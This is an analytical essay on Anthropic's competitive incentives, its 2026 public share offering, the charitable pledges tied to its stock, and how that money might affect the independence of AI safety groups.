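Amodei's own explanation is that labs need to slow down together. This would account for a company that races and asks for restraint at the same time. Suppose that the chief executive of Northlight, the imaginary lab, believes that there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if every company races and 10 per cent if they all slow down. If Northlight slows down alone, the whole field moves a little more slowly, which lowers the risk by one percentage point. But a less careful rival takes the lead, which he thinks raises it by two:

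20 − 1 + 2 = 21 per cent

He would keep racing while sincerely campaigning for a law that slowed everyone. His decision depends on the two points he assigns to his own company's leadership, a figure nobody can measure and he has strong reason to exaggerate. If Northlight is no safer than its rivals, slowing down alone would reduce the risk to 19 per cent. Critics and defenders of Anthropic who agree about the dangers of AI can still disagree about how many points to assign to its leadership.

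Much of Anthropic's behaviour fits partial influence. It replaced its pledge to pause with promises that depend largely on what its competitors do, and then asked for a law to bind them. According to Mowshowitz, it told investors in October that its business would lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects competition to test other safeguards too. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, she asks whether American labs will rethink their models' limits when customers can turn to Chinese models that answer almost anything. She thinks the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

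Anthropic's delay in November fits this reading less well. OpenAI was competing strongly and Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed in the third quarter, so a company that put safety first only when the commercial risk was low might have gone ahead. Anthropic could perhaps afford to wait, since Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, but he also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and those bills continue during a delay. Either Amodei was willing to accept a larger loss for safety than this reading predicts, or the delay cost less than he claimed.

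The theory also risks being impossible to disprove, because its defenders can explain both caution and recklessness by how much competition a lab faced. Avoiding this requires specifying beforehand what a believer would do with a clear lead. Anthropic did so in its 2026 policy when it promised to delay if it had a highly capable model and no competitor was close. If a lab reached that position and carried on anyway, that would be strong evidence against the partial-influence reading. Belief is also not always necessary for a lab to adopt a safety framework, since Meta published one under a chief executive who had dismissed doomsday talk.

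### What Anthropic's shares could pay for

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and received a board seat. Far more money may soon flow the other way. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 18 November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic, its founders and its staff have said they will give away much of their stock. The table converts the estimates Canelakes reports to the $83 share price.

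| Source | Value at $83 a share | How firm is it? | Who chooses the recipients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has transferred the shares, but to a company that it wholly owns | Anthropic, which has yet to explain the fund's governance |
| Staff pledges | $20 billion | Generally irrevocable once a charity has the shares | Individual employees |
| Company's match | $46 billion | Set out in plan documents filed with the prospectus; depends on staff gifts | Presumably the same employees |
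| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Not legally binding | The seven founders |

The total is $248 billion, about a sixth of the company. Nearly half of it depends on the founders' promise to give away 80 per cent of their equity. The prospectus describes this promise as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that few technology executives have actually managed to give away their fortunes.

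The Public Benefit Fund is firmer, but Anthropic controls it. The company put in 846.8 million shares, 5 per cent of its stock as of 30 June. The board can choose to add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the fund is a limited liability company rather than a charity so that it can switch between kinds of giving. The paper also rules out using the fund's equity for lobbying or political donations. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action was separate from the fund.

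Staff gifts are the most likely to reach the safety community soon. About half of employees take part, and Anthropic matches share donations three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. It matches them in non-voting Class N stock, so recipients gain no power over the lab. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, much of the money may stay in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no deadline for passing donations on.

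Nobody knows how much money will go to work on AI risk. Anthropic has said its fund might support workers who lose their jobs, traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. In *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, Woo expects researchers' ties to effective altruism to favour causes that other donors overlook, including wild animals. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* lists Holden Karnofsky among Anthropic's main links to effective altruism.

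Even a small share of the staff gifts and the match would be large by the standards of AI safety funding. One per cent would be about $660 million, or 22 times the grant that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI. An eighth would roughly equal everything that Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor, has directed to all its causes since 2014.

### Can critics live on a lab's money?

Donors can change which views are most prominent in a field without threatening anybody, by funding the groups they agree with. In a hypothetical field of ten safety groups with budgets of $10 million each, five want the labs to stop and five want to work with them. Anthropic's employees, who chose to work at a lab, would probably find the second five more sensible. If their gifts doubled those five groups' budgets, the groups' share of the total funding would rise from half to two-thirds. They could then hire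 more researchers and hold more conferences, and an outsider might conclude that expert opinion had shifted even though nobody had changed their mind.

People may also censor themselves. A director who hopes for a large gift has a reason to soften a report on Anthropic, even if no donor has asked her to. A charity that holds Anthropic shares, or expects some, also loses money when the price falls. Between the first day of trading and the following Monday, the share price fell from about $95 to $87.64, which cut the estimated value of the fund, the staff pledges and the match by $12 billion. A strict law against training larger models could reduce that value much further, so some of the groups best placed to argue for the law could lose money if it passed.

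This problem is older than the share sale. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn both funded the safety community while holding early stakes in Anthropic, though Moskovitz and his wife moved their stake into a nonprofit last year so that they would not profit personally. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn, still signed the "MisAnthropic" statement. A critic can therefore remain outspoken despite such a connection, but Tegmark is well known and may be harder to intimidate than the director of a small group with one large donor.

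The new money could make some groups more independent. For years much of the field relied on Coefficient Giving. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, says he does not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in the coming growth. If half of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees give, a group that offends one donor could turn to more than 2,000 others. But these donors all work or have worked for the same company, hold the same stock and may take advice from the same few philanthropic advisers. Still, wealth makes it easier for employees to resign, and some may then fund criticism that they could not publish while they worked there.

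Groups can limit the danger by selling donated shares as soon as they arrive and by publishing how much of their income comes from the labs and their staff. A group that audits Anthropic has the most to lose from such gifts, because readers need to trust its favourable findings as well as its criticisms. Most of the money has not been given yet, so nobody can say how strongly it will affect the field. A researcher could record what each group says about Anthropic now and compare it with what the group says in 2028. Groups that took the money might have been friendlier to begin with, so the researcher would need to measure how far each group's position moved after the first large gift.
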